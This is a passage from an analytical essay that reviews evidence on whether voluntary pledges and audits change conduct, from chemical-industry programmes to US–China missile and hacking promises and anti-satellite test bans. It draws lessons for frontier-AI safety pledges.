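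To solve the selection problem, they looked for reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant under study, which economists call instrumental variables. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. Membership also covers Dow's plant in Louisiana, where the pressure in New Jersey should have no direct influence on pollution. If plants whose owners joined for such outside reasons later pollute more than comparable plants, membership is the likely cause.

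Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of progress. However, the size of the estimate is fragile. The draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution relative to the number of employees, found no effect on average and increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the model. The method is also invalid if a company applies what it learns from cleaning up one plant to its others.

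Responsible Care appears to have done better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again with an instrumental variable, and found that members' safety improved. Responsible Care did not require third-party verification of safety practices in those years either. The difference is likely because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and is widely reported, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

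### A standard with auditors

The environmental standard ISO 14001 requires more of its members in one respect, because certification depends on an outside audit. The International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, introduced it in 1996. To be certified, a plant must review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and have a plan for correcting problems. The auditor checks that this management system exists and returns every year. A company may also audit itself and declare that it meets the standard, although the organization strongly encourages outside certification.

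Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared 3,709 American plants subject to clean air rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a plant as out of compliance with those rules. This is different from measuring pollution, because the rules mostly concerned equipment and procedures.

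Plants with middling compliance records were more likely to join than those that had always complied in 1995 and 1996 or those that never had. To correct for such differences, Potoski and Prakash first modelled which plants would seek certification, using their size, inspections, past compliance, emissions and surroundings. They then estimated the effect of certification on later compliance, allowing for unmeasured traits that might influence both. They found that certified plants spent nearly 8 percentage points less time out of compliance than they would have without certification, a difference they put at about 25 days a year.

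The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from roughly 4 to 52 days. It also depends heavily on the correction for selection. The averages in the article differ much less, with certified plants out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. The corrected estimate therefore implies that the plants that joined had hidden weaknesses and would have done worse without certification. That is plausible, since the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care also had worse records, but it makes the result sensitive to assumptions about unmeasured traits.

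Potoski and Prakash suggested that plants improved because a management system helps those that break rules out of ignorance, and an annual audit deters those that would cut corners on purpose. Both explanations remain conjectures. The data contain no comparison between plants with and without auditors, although regulators and managers repeatedly told the researchers in interviews that outside audits helped prevent shirking. Plants may also have joined other voluntary programmes that contributed to the improvement.

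Prakash and Potoski's later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), also reported favourable results, with ISO 14001 members on average polluting less and complying better with regulations. Other researchers' results were mixed. One study found lower emissions among members, another found some evidence of no effect, and a study of British sites found that neither ISO 14001 nor a similar European scheme improved compliance.

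### Learning without checks

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000. Companies that join endorse principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. The chief executive sends a letter of support, and the company then reports on its progress each year. Nobody verifies the reports. For most of the Compact's first decade, a new member could go four years without filing one before the UN removed it from the list.

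This was deliberate. John Ruggie, who helped design the Compact, described its core as a forum in which companies would share examples and gradually agree on good practice. Like Chayes and Chayes, he expected dialogue and knowledge to achieve much of what others wanted from enforcement. Critics called the result "bluewashing", because companies could associate themselves with the UN and its blue flag without changing much.

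Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, tested these views using data on 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010. They used ratings by analysts who recorded "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, separately from "concerns", such as hazardous waste or a recent scandal over labour conditions. A company can usually add a strength cheaply, but removing a concern may mean changing how it makes its products. Earlier research had found that environmental concerns, but not strengths, were associated with actual pollution.

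Even before joining, member companies had more strengths and more concerns than non-members. Berliner and Prakash therefore compared the change in each member's ratings with the change among non-members over the same years. Strengths rose by about 1.5 standard deviations more among members, and concerns by about 0.7 more. They concluded that members were taking superficial steps while doing worse on what mattered.

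There are reasons to doubt the size of these effects. Only 42 of the companies were members. When Berliner and Prakash used the Compact's popularity among a company's peers as an instrumental variable, the estimates rose to 5.1 and 3.5 standard deviations, which is hard to believe for a programme that requires so little. When they counted strengths and concerns instead of standardising them, and again compared each company with itself, members gained about 15% more strengths and 18% more concerns. The first figure could easily be due to chance, and the second narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

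The outcome is also a rating by analysts, who may look harder at a company once it has publicly committed to good conduct. Berliner and Prakash tried to correct for this, but their model could not also remove lasting differences between companies. The study therefore gives little reason to think the Compact improved costly conduct, and weaker grounds for thinking it made conduct worse.

### Whether audit makes the difference

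These three programmes suggest that pledges work when outsiders check them, but the programmes also differ in many other ways. For example, ISO 14001 covers single plants, while the Compact covers a company's treatment of workers and the environment worldwide. A change within one programme would be a better test, and Responsible Care went through such a change.

By 2002 critics were attacking the programme for its poor results. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender named Yosie replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 all members had to be certified by outsiders. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members' plants with other American chemical plants between 1995 and 2010, before and after that change. Berliner and Prakash report that,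 in this study, members began to pollute less than non-members once the monitoring was in place.

This is the best evidence that outside audit matters, because the industry and the trade association stayed the same. But Yosie's reply shows that the association had also changed the management system. Companies that found the new rules burdensome might have left, which would improve the average among those that stayed. The result supports outside audit but doesn't show how much of the improvement it caused.

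Two sets of findings count against the simple rule. In Britain, certification did not improve compliance. Some unaudited promises, meanwhile, were associated with better conduct. Responsible Care's members had fewer accidents, and members of 33/50, a US government programme named for the percentage cuts it sought, reduced their releases of the chemicals it targeted. Companies already had to report those releases publicly, so outsiders could check the result without an auditor. A separate federal programme asked electricity companies to promise lower emissions, and its members did no better than other utilities.

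| Programme | Outside audit | Conduct measured | Members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | No | Toxic emissions | No better, and worse on some estimates |
| Responsible Care before certification | No | Industrial accidents | Better |
| Responsible Care after certification | Yes | Pollution | Better |
| ISO 14001 in the US | Usually | Time in breach of clean air rules | Better |
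| ISO 14001 and a European scheme in Britain | Usually | Compliance with regulations | No better |
| UN Global Compact | No | Analysts' ratings | More policies, but also more concerns |
| 33/50 | No, but releases were public | Releases of targeted chemicals | Better |

Audit is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a voluntary norm to change conduct. It seems most useful when the promised conduct is costly to the company and hard for others to see. Even then, the result depends on what the auditor examines. An ISO 14001 auditor certifies that a plant has a management system, and the plant can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved.

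Whether a voluntary programme works also depends on what happens to the auditor's findings. King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, whose own association inspects power stations. The association twice passed its assessments to the federal regulator, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. There were also few nuclear operators, and regulation limited competition between them. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, gives King's later view that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that impartial evaluation also appears to be necessary.

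Like the nuclear industry, the frontier-AI industry has the advantage of having few companies, but its companies compete harder with each other. An auditor might also confirm that an AI company has a safety framework and a committee to oversee it without learning whether anyone there would delay a profitable model.

### When states adopt the form

Governments are harder to study than factories because there are fewer of them and they seldom report their conduct in the same units. The most optimistic findings about their voluntary pledges come from case studies. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), edited by Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, collects fourteen. In these cases, states complied well with binding environmental agreements, but often because they had promised little. They were willing to make clearer and more ambitious promises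 when the agreements were not binding.

In 1987, for example, ministers from the countries around the North Sea pledged to halve the amounts of nutrients and several dangerous substances reaching the sea by 1995. The pledge had no legal force, but senior politicians had endorsed a specific target and deadline, and governments met again to review progress. Several countries missed the target for nutrients from farming but did better on other pollutants. Because the pledge was ambitious, conduct could still have changed more than it would have under a modest treaty that every country kept.

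The cases don't show how much the pledge itself contributed, because no one can observe what the North Sea governments would have done without it. European laws on sewage and nitrates followed within a few years, so part of the improvement may be due to binding rules. If the pledge made those rules easier to pass, that would also be an effect of the pledge, but a comparison of signatories with non-signatories would not capture it.

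A pledge can also change a state's laws without changing its practice. Andrew Walter called this mock compliance in *Governing Finance* (2008), a study of how Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand adopted international financial standards after the Asian crisis of 1997–98. The standards were not treaties, but the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and investors wanted them in place. Openly rejecting them was therefore damaging, but following them could be damaging too, especially for banks and family-controlled companies with political influence.

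Governments in that position could also pass the rule and enforce it loosely, for instance by requiring banks to recognise bad loans and then letting weak banks postpone doing so. Walter found this most likely where real compliance would hurt powerful domestic interests and outsiders had trouble seeing whether it occurred. Governments complied better with standards for publishing economic data than with those for corporate governance or bank supervision, because anyone could see whether a government had published its figures.

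Four countries are a small sample, and judging the quality of supervision requires interpretation. But Walter's explanation also fits the company studies. Members of the Global Compact added policies more readily than they removed problems, and members of Responsible Care adopted codes without cutting pollution any faster. A government that signed the Seoul Declaration would be doing the equivalent if it set up a safety institute and appointed a director, but the institute had no access to models.

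Julia Morse's 2019 article *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* gives more encouraging evidence on non-binding rules. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, cannot legally compel states to follow its recommendations, but it assesses them and publishes lists of those with serious shortcomings. Morse found that listed states were quicker than others to criminalize terrorist financing as the standards require. She attributed this largely to banks, which treat a listing as a sign of risk and become more wary of doing business in the country.

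The body lists states because their laws are weak, so listed states differ from unlisted ones at the outset and have more left to do. A government can also pass a new criminal law without enforcing it. The study still shows that a voluntary standard can have costly consequences if others act on the assessment. An AI pledge would need an equivalent of the banks, such as customers or insurers that refuse to deal with a developer after a bad report.

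### When states cannot comply

Pressure of that kind can work only if the target is able to do what others want. Many states lacked the capacity to meet the requirements of the International Health Regulations. Unlike the pledges above, these disease-control rules are binding, and almost every state is a party to them. The 2005 version required each state to build "core capacities", including laboratories, disease surveillance and staff able to respond to an outbreak. The deadline was 2012, with extensions for states that needed them.

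By November 2014, more than two years after the original deadline, only 64 of 193 states had told the World Health Organization that they had the required capacities. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not said what they intended to do. The claims of compliance rested mostly on states' own assessments. The organization later supported voluntary evaluations by outside experts, partly because self-assessment had proved so unreliable.

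Binding law did not create laboratories where there was no money or trained staff. This is what Chayes and Chayes would expect, and it suggests that making AI pledges binding would do little for a government that cannot test a model. Not every delay was due to incapacity. A state that could afford a laboratory might have preferred to spend the money elsewhere, and the totals do not distinguish it from a state that had no money.

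A country can also build a disease laboratory in stages more easily than it can develop the ability to evaluate frontier AI. It can begin with common diseases and known methods, and its scientists can test samples from its own patients. A safety institute, by contrast, depends on developers, often foreign ones, for access to unreleased models.

### What binding treaties achieve

It would be unfair to dismiss voluntary pledges for having small or uncertain effects if treaties do no better. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest comparison. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team had searched 11 databases and 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that tried to measure the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones.

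Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, while those in other fields, such as the environment and human rights, mostly did not. This fits the previous section's argument about retaliation, because states rarely respond to another state's mistreatment of its citizens by mistreating their own.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties seemed to work more through social pressure and shared norms than through slow legal processes. If that is right, the lack of legal force weakens a pledge less than it appears to, because governments can put social pressure on each other without a treaty. But enforcement was the only design feature in their analysis that showed potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Poirier and Hoffman drew the same lesson for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Most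 AI pledges have no enforcement.

The review is a rough baseline because researchers have measured the effects of only a few of the more than 250,000 treaties, probably those with the best data. A pooled average can also hide treaties that worked well. The underlying studies must account for selection, and combining 82 estimates reduces the influence of chance but does not remove a bias they share.

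An AI pledge with no measurable effect may therefore be about as effective as a typical treaty outside trade and finance. This gives reason to doubt that turning the pledge into a treaty would by itself help, though it does not show that the pledge works.

### What carries over to AI

King and Lenox could contradict the chemical industry's account of itself because the law required every sizeable plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined the voluntary program. Without those reports, the main evidence would have been the members' annual self-assessments, signed by their chief executives. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

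Frontier AI is closer to those industries. Arsenic can be measured in kilograms at every plant, but there is no agreed unit for how carefully a company tested a model. Two developers can both say they evaluated a system for dangerous capabilities even if one spent months on it and the other a weekend. Researchers can count published safety frameworks and named safety officers, but these resemble the easily achieved "strengths" in the Global Compact ratings, so an index based on them could rise without any change in the conduct that matters.

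Serious accidents are a poor alternative measure. King and Lenox chose emissions over accidents partly because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of a single company's performance. AI catastrophes have the same problem, since a developer that takes large risks may go years without one. Smaller incidents are more frequent, but the most open company may report the most of them. King and Lenox had a similar worry that members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more accurately.

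The numerical estimates should not be applied to AI either. Nothing suggests that an AI pledge would raise unsafe conduct by 15.9% or save 25 days of violations a year. The ways pledges fail do carry over. Signatories may join because they need a better reputation, adopt the procedures without the substance, and point to improvements that non-signatories are making too. These problems arise in chemicals, finance and human rights, under programmes with different aims, and none depends on what the signatory produces.

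The favourable results apply to frontier AI only under certain conditions. Public targets seem to help when outsiders can measure them, as with 33/50 and the North Sea. Outsiders can check a promise to publish a document by a certain date, but not a promise to keep risks at an acceptable level. Certification appears to have worked in the chemical industry, which is relevant to AI if auditors can examine tests and decisions as well as paperwork. Most states could not supply such auditors themselves and would have to rely on another government's or a private firm's.

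Even with perfect measurements, a small number of signatories would make effects hard to detect. Potoski and Prakash had 151 certified plants and could only just distinguish an effect of nearly 8 percentage points from zero. Sixteen companies first signed at Seoul. A study of 16 signatories with equally variable data would have a margin of error about three times as wide, so it would probably miss an effect of that size and could detect only one of 20 points or more. Researchers who want to know whether a particular AI pledge changed conduct will therefore rely more on reconstructing what individual signatories did and why than on averages.

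## What case histories of security pledges show

Intelligence agencies, security companies and scholars have spent years following some signatories of older pledges between rival states, which makes it possible to study individual signatories closely. Four pledges are useful here, covering missile exports, hacking, nuclear weapons and satellites. None was a treaty, and the parties to each differed in what they could build, afford or check.

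### China's missile promises

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a set of export rules that seven industrial countries adopted in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. China was not a member. The United States accused it of supplying missile technology to Pakistan and Iran, and wanted it to follow the rules without joining.

China promised three times to follow the export limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime. *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that China pledged in February 1992 to abide by the regime's original 1987 guidelines and restated the pledge jointly with the United States in October 1994. In 1994 it also accepted an "inherent capability" test, under which the rules cover any missile that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, even if the seller advertises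 a shorter range. Scoblic (2000), in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, reported the third pledge, in which China promised not to export the ballistic missile components and technology that the regime restricts.

Each promise brought China relief from sanctions. Washington lifted one set in 1992, imposed another in 1993 over transfers to Pakistan, and lifted the second set after the 1994 statement. In 2000 the Clinton administration agreed not to punish China for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, though the buyers in those countries still faced sanctions. It also resumed processing applications from American companies to launch satellites on Chinese rockets.

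The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, noted in 1995 that China had accepted only the 1987 version of the rules, which the members had since revised. A shipment could therefore violate the current rules without breaking China's promise. American officials had been clear about the conduct they expected, but the GAO judged the terms they obtained "limited and ambiguous".

Only the United States could check China's compliance, and it had to rely on intelligence because China had agreed to no inspections. A complete missile is hard to hide from a satellite, but an engineer's advice or a crate of machine parts is much easier to hide or explain away. The Congressional Research Service said Chinese supplies contributed to a trend toward more ambiguous technical aid and more missile production by the recipients themselves. The director of central intelligence still called China a "key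 supplier" of weapons technology.

In September 2001, less than ten months after China made its third promise in November 2000, Washington imposed sanctions because China had apparently violated it (Congressional Research Service, 2002). By September 2002, the Bush administration had imposed sanctions on Chinese entities five times, according to a later Congressional Research Service report (2002). Some of those sanctions concerned chemical weapons or cruise missiles, so the total isn't a count of breaches of the missile pledge.

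China did draw up a list of missile-related and dual-use items that companies could export only with a government licence. This may have been mock compliance, since a list doesn't stop any shipments if officials approve every application. But it may also have been a necessary first step. A government without a working licensing system can't easily control what its companies export, and some of the earlier transfers could have reflected that weakness as well as official policy. To distinguish mock compliance from a first step, outsiders would need to know which sales Chinese officials approved and which they rejected.

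Any improvement may also have come from the rewards, and the pledge may mainly have recorded a bargain. China traded similar promises for relief three times, which suggests that the United States did not get what it wanted the first time. But the promises became more specific, and each one gave American officials a firmer basis for complaint. American policy was also inconsistent, since the Clinton administration encouraged China to join the regime while Congress said in a law that China should not join unless it met certain conditions.

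### A truce on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. To keep the pledge, China would have to change its conduct much more than the United States, which maintained that it did not steal trade secrets to help its companies.

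Both governments were skilled at hacking, so the gap between them was smaller than in missile technology. But the United States was better able to check compliance, because American security companies investigated break-ins for customers around the world and could often trace them. One of these companies, FireEye, published the best-known assessment nine months after the agreement.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covered 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, FireEye identified 262 cases in which these groups entered a victim's network, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

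Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word. But according to FireEye, the decline in espionage had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Espionage fell further just before Xi's visit to Washington, which FireEye thought Chinese officials might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. This later drop could be an early effect of the pledge, like the early effects Simmons and Hopkins argued treaties have, or a short pause for the visit.

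FireEye preferred three other explanations. One was the reorganisation of the Chinese military. Xi was centralising its hacking operations and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which might have reduced freelance theft. The new force that took over cyber operations was created on the last day of 2015, too late to have started the decline, but the anti-corruption campaign began early enough to have done so.

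Another explanation for the drop in intrusions was publicity. In February 2013 the APT1 report blamed years of corporate theft on a particular Chinese military unit, and more exposures followed. FireEye had some stake in this explanation because it counted APT1 as its own work. The timing also fits poorly, because the number of intrusions stayed high for more than a year after the report.

American pressure fits the dates better. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against officials of a foreign government, and intrusions began to fall within months. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against foreign hackers, and in the weeks before Xi's visit newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to impose them on Chinese companies. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* quoted FireEye's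 Kevin Mandia as saying that the threat of sanctions had contributed to the decline. If China signed to avoid sanctions, the pledge and the pressure were parts of one bargain, and nobody can neatly separate their effects.

The decline may also have been smaller than it looked, because investigators often discover a break-in long after it starts. They had two years to find an intrusion from April 2014 before FireEye published its count, but only a few weeks to find one from May 2016. The blog emptywheel raised this objection at the time. Even if investigators had found only a quarter of the May 2016 intrusions by then, the true number would have been below 20, far fewer than in April 2014, so late discovery alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

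Better concealment would be harder to rule out. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them, and some of the new ones included ways to avoid detection. FireEye described the overall threat as smaller but more focused, and found no sign that the groups had changed their methods in a coordinated way. Its data came largely from its own customers. If hackers had moved to companies with weaker security and no FireEye contract, the count would have fallen without any improvement in conduct.

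Some hacking continued after the agreement. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company. Such software has both military and commercial uses, so the theft might have been permitted espionage or a breach, depending on who received the files. The groups included contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers as well as soldiers, and a government that had promised not to "knowingly support" theft could say it knew nothing about them. An Obama administration official told Reuters that Washington was not yet ready to say China was fully complying.

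Two years later, the US government judged China's conduct more harshly. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese state-backed theft from American companies' networks had continued and grown more frequent and sophisticated. The next month US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over a hacking campaign that had allegedly run into 2018, and US officials called the campaign a breach of China's commitment. China denied the accusations. The US government had a reason to stress the worst evidence, because it had partly justified its ongoing trade war with China by pointing to such theft. The trade war had also weakened US leverage, since China was already paying tariffs and had less to gain by restraint.

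Even on the American account, the period of reduced hacking began before the pledge and lasted a few years at most. The agreement may have prolonged it. The agreement also set a standard, in words Xi had endorsed, that the United States could later accuse China of violating.

### Nuclear cuts without inspectors

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, such as nuclear artillery shells and mines. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons. In normal circumstances, it would also stop carrying tactical weapons on surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Bush challenged the Soviet Union to do something similar, but he did not wait for a treaty.

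Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he promised to eliminate all nuclear artillery munitions, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles. Weapons from surface ships and multipurpose submarines would go into central storage, as would the warheads of air defence missiles, a "portion" of which would be destroyed. Bush announced more cuts in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, followed the next day.

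Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, calls the US and Soviet nuclear pledges "reciprocal unilateral commitments" that are politically binding but not verifiable. Both countries could build and destroy nuclear weapons, so the technical gap between them was narrow. But the Soviet Union had far less money. Gorbachev's government was nearly bankrupt, and the country dissolved within three months of his announcement. Before the end of 1991, the US Congress approved money to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

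Large cuts followed. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, reports that the American nuclear stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, the largest numerical reduction the country has made in so short a time. The initiatives cannot account for all of it, because the figure includes long-range weapons as well as tactical ones and the period begins a year before the first announcement. But Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, also attribute deep cuts in tactical weapons to the initiatives.

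The method was fast because presidents could act without the approval of legislatures. The treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev signed that July had taken nine years to negotiate. By then, even a one-year delay would have been long, because Soviet warheads were spread across republics that were about to become separate countries.

It is much less certain that the cuts depended on the exchange of promises. The Cold War was ending, the Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved, and American artillery shells in Germany were no longer needed to stop an invasion. Both governments also feared that Soviet weapons could fall into the wrong hands. Each had good reasons to get rid of many of its weapons whatever the other did. Yeltsin's reply within a day suggests that his government had already prepared its cuts, though perhaps because it expected Bush to announce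 more cuts. Reciprocity probably made the cuts easier to defend at home, and generals are more likely to accept losing a weapon if a rival loses it too.

The lack of verification later led to a dispute. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry answered that Russia was carrying them out, and that the commitments had been gestures of goodwill rather than obligations. Russian officials have also said that Russia cut its tactical arsenal by three-quarters.

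Outsiders have no reliable way to settle this dispute. The two governments never agreed on how many tactical weapons either had at the start, and neither could inspect the other's storage sites. Some of the promises would be hard to assess even with inspectors. Russia could destroy a tenth of its air defence warheads and truthfully say it had destroyed a portion. UNIDIR's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons* includes a chapter by Sokov on how to strengthen the 1991 declarations with verification and transparency, and another on whether they are legally binding.

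If Russia did fall short, a lack of capacity could be part of the reason, since dismantling a warhead safely takes specialised plants and money. But Russia also had a motive to keep some of the weapons, because its conventional forces were much weaker after 1991 and tactical nuclear weapons were a cheap way to compensate. The missing information about the Russian arsenal would also help distinguish these explanations.

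Some cuts were also easier for a later government to undo than others. A dismantled warhead takes time and money to replace, but a government can return a stored one to a ship fairly quickly. Bush's pledge applied only in normal circumstances, which implicitly allowed the United States to return stored warheads to ships in a crisis.

### A ban that most signatories could not break

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth to hit a satellite. Five months earlier a Russian test had left more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. Such debris can last for decades. According to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, China's test in January 2007 created more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18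 years later.

This pledge is the easiest of the four to check. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes posts in which a State Department bureau described it as "verifiable and attributable by many parties". A government cannot hide a cloud of debris from other countries' radars, and the path of the debris helps show which satellite broke up and when.

The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), a resolution calling on all states to commit not to conduct such tests, passed by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Only 38 governments, including the United States, had made the commitment themselves as of November 2024, according to Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023, since updated).

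All 38 states that pledged not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests have kept the pledge, as far as public information shows. For 37 of them, this is no evidence that the pledge changed anything, because they had never shown that they could conduct such a test. *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023) found that only the United States, Russia, China and India had demonstrated the capability. Russia and China voted against the UN resolution on these tests, India abstained, and none of the three made the pledge.

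The perfect compliance rate therefore depends almost entirely on which states are in the sample. Only one of the four states that had shown they could run such a test, the United States, signed. It had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, so Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests* described the pledge as no significant practical shift.

The United States also had its own reasons to stop anti-satellite tests that create debris. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the United States depends on satellites more than most countries, which gives it an unusually strong interest in limiting debris. The tests have limited military value. Secure World Foundation points out that everyone can see who launched the missile, that the debris threatens the attacker's satellites too, and that destroying one satellite achieves little against a large network. The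 Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* makes a similar case. If that is right, the United States gave up little by stopping.

No destructive anti-satellite missile test has come to light since Russia's in November 2021. This is only weak evidence that the norm is spreading to states outside the pledge, because eleven years passed between the American test in 2008 and India's in 2019, before any such pledge existed.

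The pledge's narrow wording leaves out other weapons, such as satellites that attack other satellites. It also doesn't prohibit a country from developing the same kind of missile, firing it at a simulated target or using it in war. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary confirmed for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says China Tested Space Weapon in Low-Earth Orbit*. The United States also plans to station missile interceptors in space. Raju (2026) warns in *Space security governance* that other states would regard the interceptors as possible anti-satellite weapons, and that the interceptors could undermine talks on responsible behaviour.

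China tested a weapon in low orbit in late October 2026. CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* relayed a Reuters report that the weapon was designed to hit its target with a physical projectile, and that the test left no debris field dangerous to other spacecraft. It is unclear whether the weapon struck anything. China had not made the pledge, which would not cover a weapon fired from orbit anyway. The lack of dangerous debris could mean that the norm against creating it influences even states that reject the pledge, but China's need to protect its own satellites and astronauts is reason enough to avoid debris.

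Since 2004, Russia has promoted a different space pledge, not to be the first to place weapons in orbit. Secure World Foundation counted 37 states that had joined it as of October 2025, almost as many as have joined the American pledge. The foundation also notes evidence that in 2017, 2019 and 2021 Russia may have tested satellites able to attack other satellites. Each country has thus won support for a pledge that suits its own military plans, mostly from states that could not have broken it.

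Signatures from states without the capability may still be useful, since some of those states could acquire it. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* covers 13 countries that are developing ways to interfere with satellites, and six of them (Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea) have made the American pledge. Breaking that pledge might damage their reputations more than carrying out a test they had never renounced. A large majority at the UN could also make a test more embarrassing for Russia, China or India. Both effects are plausible, but confirming them would require evidence of how states that can run a test behave.

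Lack of expertise also discouraged some governments from joining, even though many of them had nothing to give up. Sooi interviewed diplomats and experts about why so many states had voted for the resolution without making the pledge. One reason was that developing countries lacked the technical and legal knowledge to assess the dangers of the tests or the consequences of a commitment. The sample was small, and no state that abstained took part. But the finding suggests that technical capacity can affect who signs as well as who complies.

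The same caution applies to AI. Sierra Leone has no frontier model to hold back, so a test of whether AI pledges change conduct should include what the country did only where it had a choice, such as whether to report incidents or cooperate with other governments.

### The four pledges compared

| Pledge | Capacity gap | Monitoring | Leverage | Duration of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's missile promises, 1992–2000 | Wide: the US led in missile technology and intelligence | US intelligence, without inspections | Sanctions and permission to launch American satellites | Partial and uncertain; new US sanctions within ten months of the last promise |
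| US–China agreement on commercial hacking, 2015 | Moderate: both could hack, but the US could trace attacks better | Security companies and US intelligence | Criminal charges and the threat of sanctions | A few years at most, starting before the pledge |
| Cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | Narrow in technology, wide in money | No agreed system | Reciprocal cuts and American aid | Lasting where warheads were destroyed; Russia's record disputed |
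| Ban on destructive anti-satellite missile tests, from 2022 | Very wide: one of 38 adherents had shown the capability | Any state that can track debris | Reputation | No clear change |

Good monitoring did not coincide with large changes in conduct. Anyone with a suitable radar can check the satellite pledge, but it has changed little so far. The deepest cuts followed the nuclear promises, which had no inspectors, though both governments wanted most of those cuts anyway. Monitoring probably matters more when a signatory is tempted to cheat, as China was in the missile and hacking cases. American intelligence and security companies detected enough to accuse it of breaches, but that didn't prevent new ones.

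Leverage is a better explanation for the two Chinese cases. China made its missile promises in return for sanctions relief, and its hacking fell after the United States began bringing charges. This fits the models of reciprocity and punishment, but it makes the pledges themselves look less important. The United States and China have also reached direct understandings on AI, but the United States may now have less to offer or threaten than it did in 1992 or 2015.

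These comparisons are suggestive at best. Famous cases are not a random sample, because pledges become famous when great powers make them, when the results are dramatic or when someone accuses a signatory of cheating. A promise between two small countries that quietly worked, or one that everyone forgot within a year, leaves little for historians to study. The United States was a party to all four pledges, and much of the evidence comes from American officials, companies and research institutes. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of capacity, monitoring and leverage from those of everything else that differed between them.

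Case histories are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them, because they show the order of events. China's September 2015 promise can't have started a fall in hacking that began in mid-2014, unless Chinese leaders already expected to make the promise then.

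## What audits of AI companies found after they signed

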